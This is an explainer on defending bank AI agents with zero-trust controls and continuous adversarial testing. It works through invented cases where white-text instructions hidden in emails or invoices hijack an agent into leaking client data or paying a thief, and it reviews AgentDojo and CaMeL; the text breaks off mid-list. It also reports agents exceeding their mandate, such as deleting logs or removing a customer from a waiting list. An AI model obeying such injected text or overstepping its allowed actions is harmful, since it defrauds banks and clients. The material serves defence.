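# Zero-trust architecture and continuous adversarial evaluation for frontier AI models in banks

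## Perimeter security, zero trust and AI agents in banks

Zero-trust architecture is a way of designing computer systems so that they don't accept a request merely because it comes from inside the organisation's network. Continuous adversarial evaluation means repeatedly attacking one's own AI system, mostly with automated tools, to learn how it fails. Security specialists propose both for banks that connect frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to customer records, internal software and payment systems. Zero trust got its name in 2010, and its designers had employees and laptops in mind. How well it works for a program that takes instructions in ordinary language depends on what the program does.

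### What agents do, and what banks use them for

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions. Software around the model gives it a list of available tools with a description of each. To use one, the model writes a structured request called a tool call, for instance the name `get_payment_status` followed by a payment number. The software extracts the request from the model's text, runs it, and adds the result to the text from which the model continues, so the model never accesses the payment database directly. The model may then make more tool calls before it produces a final answer. One question from a user can lead to dozens of tool calls, and another component could block any of them.

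BNY, the American custody bank, offers a typical example of how banks use AI agents. *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (PYMNTS, 2026), drawing on a Microsoft case study, describes a fund manager in Hong Kong who emails the bank at 2 a.m. New York time about a transfer that has not settled. An agent can read the email, look up the transfer in the bank's records and draft an answer, which a manager at the bank checks before it is sent.

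The best recent numbers on how common this is are in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK conduct regulator. Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had agents in use, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Headlines focused on the finding that only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The 46% with agents that carry out actions within predefined rules matter more for security, because an attacker who takes over an agent only needs it to have tools, not broad autonomy. The sample includes insurers and investment firms as well as banks, and the firms were reporting on themselves.

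Most firms do not let AI agents move money. No more than 9% of the UK respondents used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or expected to in the coming year. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that large US banks let customers' own agents view accounts but not move money on their own.

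Banks use AI agents mostly in the back office, for coding and for preparing decisions that people then make. APRA (2026), the Australian prudential regulator, saw large banks, insurers and pension trustees trying out or introducing AI in software engineering, loan processing, claims triage and disrupting scams. Agents that talk to customers are rarer. About 16% of the UK respondents had them, though by late 2025 Lloyds had announced a pilot among its employees and NatWest was testing the technology on complaints (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025).

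The worldwide share is lower. *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 52% of financial firms were piloting or running agentic AI, or 45% of traditional institutions, a group that excludes fintech companies. It also found that 63% of firms build their internal workflows on models from outside suppliers. A bank that does this has little power to change how the model behaves, but it does control the agent's tools and credentials.

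The trend is towards more action. The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

### The border and its failure

Banks, like most large organisations, built their defences on perimeter security, which means guarding the border of a network and mostly trusting what is inside it. A firewall between the internal network and the internet passes or blocks traffic according to rules about its source and destination. Employees away from the office connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that in effect places their laptops on the internal network. Careful organisations also divide the internal network into zones, with firewalls between, for example, the branch computers and the payment systems. Within a zone, though, machines largely accept one another's requests.

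*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the reference text of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares a trusted zone to an airport. Passengers go through one security checkpoint and then mix with staff and aircrew near the gates, where everyone is considered cleared.

Perimeter security depends on having a border to guard. A large organisation now has several internal networks, remote offices, people working from home and cloud services that run in other companies' data centres, and no single border encloses them all. Rose and colleagues add that once attackers cross whatever border exists, nothing hinders their lateral movement from one internal machine to the next. They call lateral movement one of the biggest challenges for US federal agencies.

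Stolen credentials are worse still, because someone with a valid password doesn't need to break in. Kindervag (2010), in *No More Chewy Centers*, described the case of Philip Cummings, who worked in 1999 and 2000 on the help desk of a company that supplied software to American credit bureaus, where he had access to clients' passwords. A crime ring offered $60 for each credit report, and Cummings set up a laptop that downloaded the reports automatically. The downloads continued until 2002, two years after he had left. The ring stole about 30,000 identities, with a direct loss of at least $2.7 million. The credit bureaus never noticed the theft, but one of their customers, Ford Motor Credit, discovered it from its bills and consumers' complaints.

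Kindervag chose the case to promote a new model of security, though a simpler remedy, changing the passwords when Cummings left, would have ended the theft. But the case does show that a perimeter defence can fail to stop thieves who have valid passwords, because the downloads required nothing else.

### Where zero trust came from

The Jericho Forum, an association of corporate security officers, was already campaigning for "de-perimeterization" in 2004, six years before Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the approach zero trust. He objected partly to the language of firewalls, which came with one port labelled "trusted" and another labelled "untrusted". He argued that trust is an idea about people and makes no sense when applied to packets of data. In his report, he called for secure access to every resource regardless of location, inspection and logging of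 all traffic, including internal traffic, and least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its present task needs.

Google adopted much the same approach after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated intrusion in 2009. BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* recounts that the company then began to rethink how its employees reach internal applications, an effort that led to a design it called BeyondCorp. Ward (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, described a radical change in which Google was doing away with the privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications onto the internet. Access in this design depends on the device, its condition and its user. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, in *BeyondCorp*, say that Google considers both internal and external networks "completely untrusted".

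NIST's text followed in August 2020 and is the version that most later work cites. Rose and colleagues start from the assumption that an attacker is already on the network. A policy decision point decides whether a request may go ahead, and a policy enforcement point passes or blocks it. The enforcement point should sit as close to the protected resource as possible, because it can apply no rule to anything that happens behind it. In the airport, that would mean a check at every gate. Their seven tenets, in plain words, are these:

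1. Every data source and every computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs the same protection, wherever it starts. Being on the office network earns nothing.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege that will do the job. Permission for one system does not carry over to another.
4. The decision follows a policy that takes account of circumstances: who or what is asking, from which device, at what time, how it has behaved before, and how sensitive the resource is.
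5. The organisation monitors the security of all its devices and software, and takes none of them to be safe by default.
6. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (establishing what they may do) come before access, and the organisation repeats them while the work goes on.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its systems, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve the policy.

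NIST's definition refers to "per-request" access decisions, but its third tenet grants access per session, and trust may have been evaluated only "sometime recently". The difference is small for an employee who opens one application. An agent, however, may make a hundred tool calls in a session and read a stranger's email partway through, in which case a check at the start of the session offers little protection. The tenets are also limited to work inside an organisation and with its partners. Rose and colleagues say that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on customers or the general public, but these groups write much of what a bank's agent reads.

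NIST uses the word "subject" for whoever makes a request. The term covers applications and other non-human entities as well as people, so a bank can apply the zero-trust tenets to an AI agent without reinterpreting them.

| | Perimeter security | Zero trust |
|---|---|---|
| What earns trust | A place inside the network, or one successful login | Identity, device, context and policy together, for the access in question; location earns nothing |
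| When checks happen | On crossing the border, or the border of an internal zone | Before access to each resource, and again during use when the policy calls for it |
| What an intruder can reach | Most of the zone, then other machines by lateral movement | The resources that the policy allows to the identity the intruder has taken over |
| What the logs hold | Traffic at the border; many organisations also log internal traffic, but passively | Access requests, the decision on each, and internal traffic, for use in later decisions |

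The right-hand column describes the design's goals, not what organisations already have. Rose and colleagues call the tenets an "ideal goal" and expect most organisations to run a mixture of the two designs. A bank also cannot simply buy zero trust. NIST's later practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, drew on 24 collaborators to explain how to build it, and *Zero Trust at 15* (Kindervag, 2025) still presents it as a strategy that "refused to become a product".

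Zero trust limits an intruder to what the captured identity is allowed to do (third row). If that identity belongs to an agent with wide permissions, this reduces the intruder's reach only slightly.

### Prompt injection

An agent at an imaginary bank has the same job as BNY's, answering emails about unsettled transfers. A thief sends it an email that asks an ordinary question about a payment. Below the question, in white letters on a white background, the thief has added an instruction to look up another client's last ten transfers and include them in the reply.

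Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into a conversation with the model, and indirect when the text arrives in data the model reads, such as an email, a web page or the reference line of a payment. For a bank, indirect injection is usually more dangerous. A customer who tricks a chatbot directly gains only what the chatbot can reach in that customer's session, which in a well-built system is the customer's own account. An attacker who plants text in an email that an agent reads can use the access of the employee or department the agent works for.

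The trick is possible because a language model receives the bank's standing instructions, the employee's request and the contents of the email as one stream of text. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to respect the marks, but the marks are also input, and nothing forces the model to obey them. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, write that language models "do not inherently distinguish" trusted instructions from hostile content in data. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) likewise says that an agent's inputs can influence its behaviour as well as its outputs.

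The thief's email can pass through a border defence. It arrives through the mail gateway, which has to accept emails from clients, and it contains only English text, with no malicious program for a scanner to find. The agent reads it on a server inside the network and looks up the other client's transfers from an internal address, with valid credentials. The reply leaves as ordinary outgoing mail. The bank set up each of these steps on purpose, and the thief's own computer never enters the network. If a manager reviews each reply, as at BNY, the theft probably fails at the last step, provided the manager still reads carefully after two hundred drafts.

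Li and colleagues call this the "hijacked authorized agent". The agent passes authentication and authorisation because its credentials and permissions are real. They write about supercomputing clusters, where the attacker hides instructions in shared data files, but their reasoning applies to banks with little change. Their criticism covers zero trust as well as the perimeter. They argue that existing zero-trust deployments concentrate on who is asking and in what context, and that an agent with a valid identity can still be doing something outside its task.

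That criticism seems right about common practice but only half right about the NIST design, whose tenets already call for least privilege for each task and for policies that consider past behaviour. An ordinary zero-trust rule that let the agent open only the records of the client whose email it was handling would have stopped the thief. But somebody has to write that rule, and an agent is useful largely because nobody has to spell out its tasks in advance. Much of the argument about zero trust for agents is about how narrow such rules can be before the agent is no longer worth having.

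JPMorganChase scales its safeguards to the agent. A confined agent that can only read gets lighter controls. The bank reserves continuous enforcement for agents that process untrusted inputs, have access to sensitive data and hold authority to act externally, a combination it calls the "lethal trifecta". The imaginary email agent has all three. Removing any one of them would prevent the theft as described, so the trifecta is a handy test for a bank deciding where to start. The test is less useful for assessing the risk of mistakes and sabotage inside the bank, because neither requires an outside channel.

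A bank can check its access rules by reading them, but the practical way to learn how a model will respond to a cleverly worded email is to send it some. Red teaming is attacking one's own system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Security teams have long done this to networks and buildings, typically as an exercise with a start and an end. An agent changes whenever the supplier updates the model or the bank adds a tool, so earlier results may not hold for the current version. The proposed solution is continuous adversarial evaluation, which repeats the attacks throughout the system's life and after each change.

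### A hijacked agent and an AI-equipped attacker

Discussions of AI and bank security often conflate two threats that require different responses. In the first, the bank's own AI agent causes damage because an attacker has hijacked it or it has made a mistake. In the second, an outsider uses a frontier model to attack the bank, for example by finding flaws in its software. This can happen even if the bank has no agents.

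APRA distinguishes attacks on a bank's own AI from attacks carried out with AI. Its letter to the industry lists prompt injection and the manipulation of autonomous agents among the attack paths that come with adopting AI, and deals separately with "high capability AI frontier models such as Anthropic Mythos" as a source of stronger cyberattacks. Surveys often don't make this distinction. In the UK survey, 57% of respondents rated the present risk of AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% did so for the next one to three years, but the question does not separate the two kinds of attack.

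The threats partly overlap. An attacker can use a frontier model to write the injected emails, and internal zero-trust controls limit lateral movement by any intruder. But most of the remedies differ. A bank mainly needs to find and patch its flaws faster to defend against outsiders who use AI. Patching does little against a hijacked or mistaken agent, since there may be no ordinary flaw to patch, so the bank has to limit what the agent is allowed to do and improve how it behaves under attack.

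## How zero-trust controls govern an agent's actions

A bank's accounts department uses an AI agent to handle supplier invoices. Working on behalf of Marta, an accounts clerk, the agent opens each invoice that arrives by email, looks up the matching purchase order and prepares a payment of up to €5,000 in the bank's payment system. One morning it opens a genuine invoice for €4,200 from the company that cleans the branches. A thief who has broken into the cleaning company's mailbox has added a line in white text at the foot of the page with an instruction to pay the thief's account instead, and the model follows it.

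Much of the argument for zero trust uses imaginary cases to show what each control would guarantee if it worked as specified. Suppose every payment request has to pass one checkpoint, which refuses any account missing from the bank's own supplier records. Then no wording in an invoice can send money to an account outside those records, even if it fools the model. This conclusion holds only if there is no other route to the payment system, the records are correct, and nobody has loosened the rule. Only experiments and experience can show how often these conditions hold and how often such attacks succeed.

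Two sets of official work cover these controls. On 1 May 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). In one of its scenarios, which resembles Marta's case, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert.

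NIST's work is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper consists largely of questions to the public, including how zero-trust principles can apply to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference talk that still described the demonstration project as planned. A bank building such an agent now has many recommendations and standards to draw on, but no NIST reference system to copy.

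### Identity, delegation and credentials

The first control gives the agent a non-human identity, which has its own credentials and belongs to a program rather than a person. The bank issues the agent a secret cryptographic key and a certificate that ties the key to the agent's name. When the agent connects to another system, each side proves that it holds the right key. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want a register of approved agents, with access refused to any agent or key not on it.

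These controls do not stop the payment to the thief. The identity check passes because the request does come from the invoice agent, so the control only records which agent made it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, describes employees giving agents their own passwords as a common pattern. If Marta had done this, the bank's logs would record her, not the agent, as having paid the thief.

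A register covers only the bank's own agents, so the bank needs another way to check outside agents, such as one that sends invoices for a cleaning company. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (Wang, Raskar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared index in which outside certifiers sign statements about what each agent is and can do, and can later revoke them. This would expose an impostor, but it would not help if a genuine agent forwarded an invoice that someone had tampered with.

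The next control limits the agent's authority. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegating access, lets the bank issue a token, a digital permit with a stated scope. The token can link the agent to Marta and give it only some of her powers. Marta may prepare payments of up to €50,000 and correct supplier records, but the agent's token only lets it read invoices and prepare payments of up to €5,000. This limits the damage but still lets the agent prepare the €4,200 payment. Had the agent run under Marta's full account, the white line could have led it to use any of her powers.

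Delegation is also the usual answer to the confused deputy problem, in which someone with low privileges manipulates a program with high privileges into acting for them. With delegation, the system checks the rights of the person who made the request as well as those of the program. If a trainee with no payment rights told the agent to pay a friend, this check would block the payment. The invoice gets past it because the agent is working on behalf of Marta, who has the right to prepare payments. The system doesn't check the thief's rights, because the thief only wrote text in a document and never appears as a user.

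Many agents carry an API key (a fixed password for a software service) or a long-lived token that works for whoever presents it. NIST points out that these don't prove identity, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Zero-trust controls replace them with short-lived tokens, such as one that expires after five minutes and works only at the payment system. The Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession standard also makes the token useless to anyone who lacks the agent's secret key.

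The bad payment still goes through, because the agent gets a fresh token for it as it would for any other payment. The control helps against another version of the attack, in which the white line tells the agent to email its token to the thief, because the token wouldn't work for the thief. Guidance on protecting tokens is relatively mature. NIST (2026) announced final guidelines in September, and *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. NIST also warns that an agent pursuing a goal may find a forgotten password and use it, so the bank has to remove old credentials elsewhere too.

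### The check at the tool call

By now the request to pay the thief comes with a genuine identity, a valid delegation and a fresh token. The model writes a tool call, `prepare_payment`, with the invoice number, the amount and the thief's account number. In a zero-trust design, the call goes to a gateway, the policy enforcement point, instead of straight to the payment system as it would in a simple set-up. The gateway sends the details to the policy decision point, which approves the call, refuses it or requires human approval.

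Two features of the design matter more than the choice of product. First, the payment system should accept requests only from the gateway, and the gateway should hold the credential for it, so the agent cannot bypass the gateway. Second, the rules must run in ordinary software outside the model. A bank can write "never pay an unknown account" into the model's standing instructions, but the model receives that rule in the same stream of text as the thief's instructions and may follow those instead.

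The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central policy decision point that verifies identity and authorisation for each request. They warn about stale "allow" decisions, where a system checks permissions once at start-up and an attacker later exploits the result. In their example, an agent that sorts customer support tickets keeps relying on stored permissions after an attacker compromises its scheduling component. The attacker reaches account-management functions, and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

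Whether the gateway stops the bad payment depends on its rule. If the rule allows the invoice agent to use `prepare_payment`, the gateway approves the payment and the money goes to the thief. Many access-control systems use rules about this general, so a bank could install one, call it zero trust and, in this case, get only a record of the payment.

The gateway can also enforce a list of approved tools. The Five Eyes agencies recommend restricting agents to a list of tools and versions that the organisation regularly verifies. Signatures support the list. A tool's publisher signs a short fingerprint of the code with a secret key, and the bank's software blocks code that doesn't match the signed fingerprint. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe attackers who publish malicious tools under names similar to those of real ones. They also advise a standard format for tool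 descriptions, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

Signature checking allows the bad payment because the agent makes it with the bank's own, properly signed payment tool. If the line of white text had told the agent to fetch a different payment tool from the internet, the check would have blocked that tool. A signature shows who published the code and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is harmless. An attacker inside the publisher's systems could get a malicious version signed.

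### Limits on amount and payee

The €5,000 limit would stop a payment of €42,000 but not one of €4,200, so it caps the loss on each payment but not the total. Twenty doctored invoices for €4,900 each would cost the bank €98,000. The bank therefore also needs a limit on the daily total, so the policy decision point has to keep a running total across requests.

A rule about the payee is the first control that stops the theft. The bank could write its policy so that a payment goes ahead only if all of these hold:

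- The request comes from the invoice agent, acting for Marta.
- The invoice matches an open purchase order that the bank has not yet paid.
- The amount agrees with the order, is no more than €5,000 and keeps the day's total under €20,000.
- The account is the one in the bank's own record for that supplier.

The gateway refuses the payment because the thief's account fails the last condition. This works even if the model detects nothing suspicious, because the gateway relies on a record that no invoice can change. An even simpler design removes the account number from the tool call. The agent enters a supplier number and the payment system looks up the account, so the agent has no field in which to enter the thief's account number.

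The thief's obvious next move is to tamper with the supplier record. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that runs on an old account with broad permissions. During a routine data fix, it changes suppliers' bank details, and the finance system approves the changes automatically. If a thief exploited a similar gap, the payee rule would find a match, because the invoice and the supplier record would both show the thief's account. The invoice agent must therefore be unable to edit supplier records, and somebody should confirm each change by calling the supplier on a phone number the bank already had. This check makes sense even without AI, since a false notice of new bank details can also fool a clerk.

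The rule has gaps even when the records are accurate. A new supplier has no record yet, so a person has to create one. The rule also doesn't stop an improper payment to the correct account. For example, a dishonest supplier could hide a line of text that leads the agent to treat a disputed bill as resolved. Matching the bill against the purchase order catches some of these cases.

### Outbound connections and the model provider

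A bank can also restrict where the agent's computer may connect. The invoice agent needs only the mailbox, the gateway and the model, so a firewall can block every other address. This stops the agent from uploading the supplier list to a website if a white line tells it to. If the agent can send email, the thief could tell it to email the list instead, so the bank would have to restrict recipients too. These restrictions don't stop the bad payment, because the money leaves through the payment system.

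The connection to the model is harder to close because most financial firms use models from outside suppliers, so the text the model works on leaves the bank. For one invoice, the agent's software sends the provider the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the invoice text, including the hidden line. The model writes a tool call to look up the purchase order, and the software sends the provider the result, usually with all the earlier text. Booth and colleagues point out that an agent may fetch tools and data for the model several times. By the end, the provider has received supplier names, prices, and perhaps employees' names and account numbers. It does not need the bank's passwords and tokens, which should stay with the gateway. If payments run on supplier numbers, it does not need the account numbers either, so the bank can replace them with placeholders before sending the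 text.

Li and colleagues see the connection between an agent and its model provider as the best route for sending out stolen data. The traffic is encrypted, heavy and already approved, and an agent contacting its model looks normal. This risk applies to any bank that lets agents connect directly to the provider. A thief would still need a way to read the data that arrives there, such as their own account with the provider. A firewall rule that names only the provider's address doesn't separate traffic to that account from traffic to the bank's. Sending all model traffic through a gateway would help, because the gateway can inspect the text before encrypting it and can attach the bank's own credential.

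Some banks may prefer a private connection, a reserved route to the provider that avoids the public internet. It makes interception harder and can let the provider reject the bank's credentials when they are used from anywhere else. The provider still receives the same text, and the contract determines how long the provider keeps it, who there can read it and whether it is used for training. The private connection also carries the hidden instruction, so it does not prevent the bad payment.

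The bank pins the model version by naming it in every request, tests each new version before switching and keeps the ability to roll back, in line with Five Eyes advice. Pinning means the bank's test results still describe the model it is running, but it doesn't stop the payment either. If the white line works on a pinned model today, it will probably work tomorrow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want cryptographic proof that agents run unmodified code. A bank can arrange that for its own software, but for a model on another company's machines it depends largely on what the provider offers. The provider also decides when to retire an old version.

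### Human approval

If the bank has no payee rule, or the cleaning company is too new to have a record, the payment goes to Marta for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to require human approval before any high-impact action, and to let designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need it. Requiring Marta's approval can stop the theft, but whether it does depends a good deal on what her screen shows.

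An employee approving an agent's payment can spot a wrong account number if the screen shows the number from the payment itself beside the one printed on the invoice. A summary written by the agent, such as "September cleaning, €4,200, matches the order", gives her no reason to object, because a hijacked model would have written the summary as well as the payment. Her approval also has to apply to that exact amount and account, or the agent could change them afterwards.

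An agent that asks for approval too often trains its user to click "allow" without reading, even if the approval screen is good. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to a known attack on logins, in which criminals send repeated sign-in requests until the person taps "yes" to make them stop. Marta might approve sixty payments a day for months before the bad one arrives. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one remedy, where a person agrees to a planned set of actions instead of confirming every step. That cuts the number of clicks, but a plan to pay the morning's invoices would include the thief's. It would probably work better to send Marta only the unusual payments, such as those to new accounts, and leave the rest to the policy.

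Approval screens can also create a security risk. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets an agent request more information from its user. NIST observes that an agent could use this feature to obtain the user's password and then impersonate them, and the protocol includes a warning against using it for sensitive information.

The Five Eyes agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. If text in an invoice misleads the first agent, a second agent that reads the same invoice may be misled too. The second agent would be a better check if it saw only the amount, the supplier and the account.

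### Logging and revocation

If the payment has got this far, logging can record it but not stop it. A useful log holds the invoice as it arrived, the tool call, the decision and the version of the policy behind it, and the approver's name, so that investigators could find the white line. Without these details, they would see only an authorised agent making an authorised payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that such legitimate-looking records delay detection. They also expect agents' logs to be very large and repetitive, which makes the relevant entry hard to find.

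An agent must not be able to edit logs that could serve as evidence. The agencies describe an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

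A log can limit losses if somebody acts on it quickly. The cleaning company might take a month to complain about its missing €4,200. Comparing the day's payments with the supplier records every night would reveal the problem within hours, perhaps before the thief tries the next invoice.

The bank then revokes the agent's access by removing it from the register and issuing it no more tokens. Marta can carry on working because the agent had its own identity. Any token still in use expires within five minutes, or immediately if the gateway checks for revocation on every call. This stops the next bad payment, but it stops the first one only if the money hasn't left yet, which is a good reason to have the agent prepare payments some hours before the bank releases them. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent. The Five Eyes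 guidance goes further, with rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

Halting an agent doesn't undo what it has done. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. It reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, then could not undo the removal. No attacker was involved, and the assistant did what its user wanted, but in a way the user had not approved.

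### Authorising actions as well as access

The main objection to zero trust for agents is that a hijacked agent still has real credentials and permissions. Li and colleagues extend this objection to most of the standard defences. Software that looks for unusual behaviour finds little, because the agent's actions remain broadly consistent with its role. Isolating the agent gives limited protection, because it needs its files, tools and network connections to do its job. They write that defenders check "identity, but not intent". The invoice case largely supports their argument, because identity, delegation, short-lived credentials and signed tools all worked as specified and still let the payment to the thief through.

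Zero-trust controls need to authorise each action an agent takes, as well as its access. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs what data a system may reach, from "action control", which governs, at the moment the system acts, what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. For the invoice agent, an access rule determines whether it may use the payment tool, while an action rule determines whether it may pay this amount to this account for this invoice today.

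Ordinary OAuth tokens carry broad labels such as "payments". NIST points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, which allows much finer permissions, such as a payment of a set amount to a specific payee. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry the details of a request along a chain of people and agents, so that authority shrinks at each handover.

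Action rules check facts that the bank can verify for itself, such as whether a payment is going to the supplier's account. They do not detect an agent's intent any better than access rules do. This approach works well for payments, because the bank has an independent record of the correct account. It works less well for an agent that drafts replies to clients, because no record shows what a good reply would contain. A rule can restrict whose data the agent may read and who may receive the email, but it can't determine whether the email is true.

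Where there is no such record, the bank can look at where a value came from. Booth and colleagues list data-flow tracking as an area of interest, so that a policy can take account of the source of an agent's inputs. Software could label everything from the invoice as outside data and refuse any payment whose account number carried that label. The bank could also split the job between two agents, with roles similar to the "Reader" and "Actuator" that the Five Eyes agencies suggest. The agent that reads invoices would have no payment tool and would pass on only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, so the agent that prepares payments would never see the white line. The reader could still pass on a false amount, but comparing it with the purchase order would expose it.

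Li and colleagues propose another layer of control for actions that don't pass through a gateway. Each agent gets a profile, based on its task, that lists the files it may open, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may run and the amount of data it may move. Software on the same computer watches what the agent does and can slow it down, suspend it or shut it down when it acts outside the profile. Researchers have tested this design and several others, with varying results.

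### What action rules leave open

A series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden result. Suppose the invoice agent may update suppliers' email addresses, which seems harmless, and the bank confirms changes of account by email. A line of white text in one invoice gets the agent to replace the cleaning company's email address with the thief's. A week later the thief requests a change of account, the bank sends the confirmation to the thief, and the supplier record now holds the thief's account number. Each step follows its own rule, yet the €4,200 payment now passes the payee check that stopped it before.

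A policy can deal with a risky combination of actions once somebody has thought of it, for instance by requiring a phone call whenever a supplier's contact details have changed recently. But the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. Several agents create still more combinations, because one can leave data where another picks it up, and a monitor that watches each agent separately may not detect the problem. Booth and colleagues warn that an agent may also combine facts its user is individually allowed to see into something the user has no right to see.

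The policy may be wrong. The gateway enforces mistaken rules as well as correct ones, and permissions tend to widen as people add exceptions and forget to remove them. Least privilege also depends on someone knowing what the task needs. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment, but they don't offer an answer. Defining what an agent needs is manageable for invoices, because the task is narrow and accountants have long written rules for it, but it may not be for investigating why a transfer failed.

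Li and colleagues allow a language model to write the profile from a description of the task. The model can do this before the agent reads anything from outside, so a fraudulent invoice would arrive too late to influence the rules. A badly worded task description would still produce a bad profile, which a person would have to notice.

Tighter rules also send more payments to Marta for approval, and she reads each one less carefully. A payment goes to her whenever the policy doesn't settle whether to allow it, because the supplier is new or the amount differs slightly from the order. Loosening the rules would reduce her workload, but more payments would go through without anyone checking them. More accurate rules would address both problems, but they require good supplier records and people who understand the work, and a bank can't get these from a security product.

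The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommend many controls, but still advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. An agent that can send money to an outside account hardly fits that description, but one that fills in a payment for a supplier already on record, and leaves the release to someone else, comes much closer.

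## Experiments on access and data-flow controls for agents

Researchers measure how often a control fails and how much legitimate work it blocks by giving an agent a set of tasks, hiding an attacker's instructions in the data it reads, and running the tasks with and without the control. Most of these experiments use AgentDojo, a simulated environment that includes a small bank.

### A simulated bank

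*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four environments: an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. The bank consists of made-up account data and 11 tools that read or change it. A user gives the agent one of 16 tasks, such as paying the bill in a file called `bill-december-2023.txt`. The attacker has one of nine goals, such as sending as much money as possible to their own account, and plants text in places where an outsider could realistically write. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 test cases.

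A short program scores each run by inspecting the accounts afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. They report three numbers. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

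The original results are now out of date. The models of mid-2024 solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best of them. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too. But the test is still in use, and by 2026 it had grown to more than 900 combinations of task and attack, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

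An agent can have an attack success rate of zero simply because it did not act. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes trials in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored zero under its default instructions. The records showed that it often put off financial actions when the request lacked detail, so the researchers added an instruction to act without asking for clarification. A bank may be happy with an agent that asks questions, but a zero caused by hesitation is not evidence that a defence works. Attack success rates are therefore hard to interpret without benign utility, the rate at which the agent completes legitimate tasks.

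Newer tests mostly extend AgentDojo in areas where it is too easy. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) uses AgentDojo's simulated bank to study leaks of customers' data. AgentDyn, described in *StepGuard* (2026), has longer tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Some require the agent to follow helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence that ignores all outside instructions fails them. In AgentLAB, the harmful step becomes possible only after several legitimate ones.

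*AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to study why an injection failed and write a better one. It also sorts the 16 banking tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. Four requests specify everything, eleven leave the agent to find some detail, and one leaves open what to do. This is a problem for any defence that trusts only the user's request, because most of these requests don't contain all the information the agent needs.

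### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025, tries to make an agent safe through its design instead of relying on the model to resist. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two language models, much like the split between an agent that reads invoices and one that prepares payments. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the mechanism. Applied to the bill in the simulated bank, it would work roughly like this:

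1. The planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and nothing else. It writes a short Python program: read the file, extract the amount and the account number, send the payment.
2. Separate software runs the program and puts the contents of the file in a variable. The planning model never sees them.
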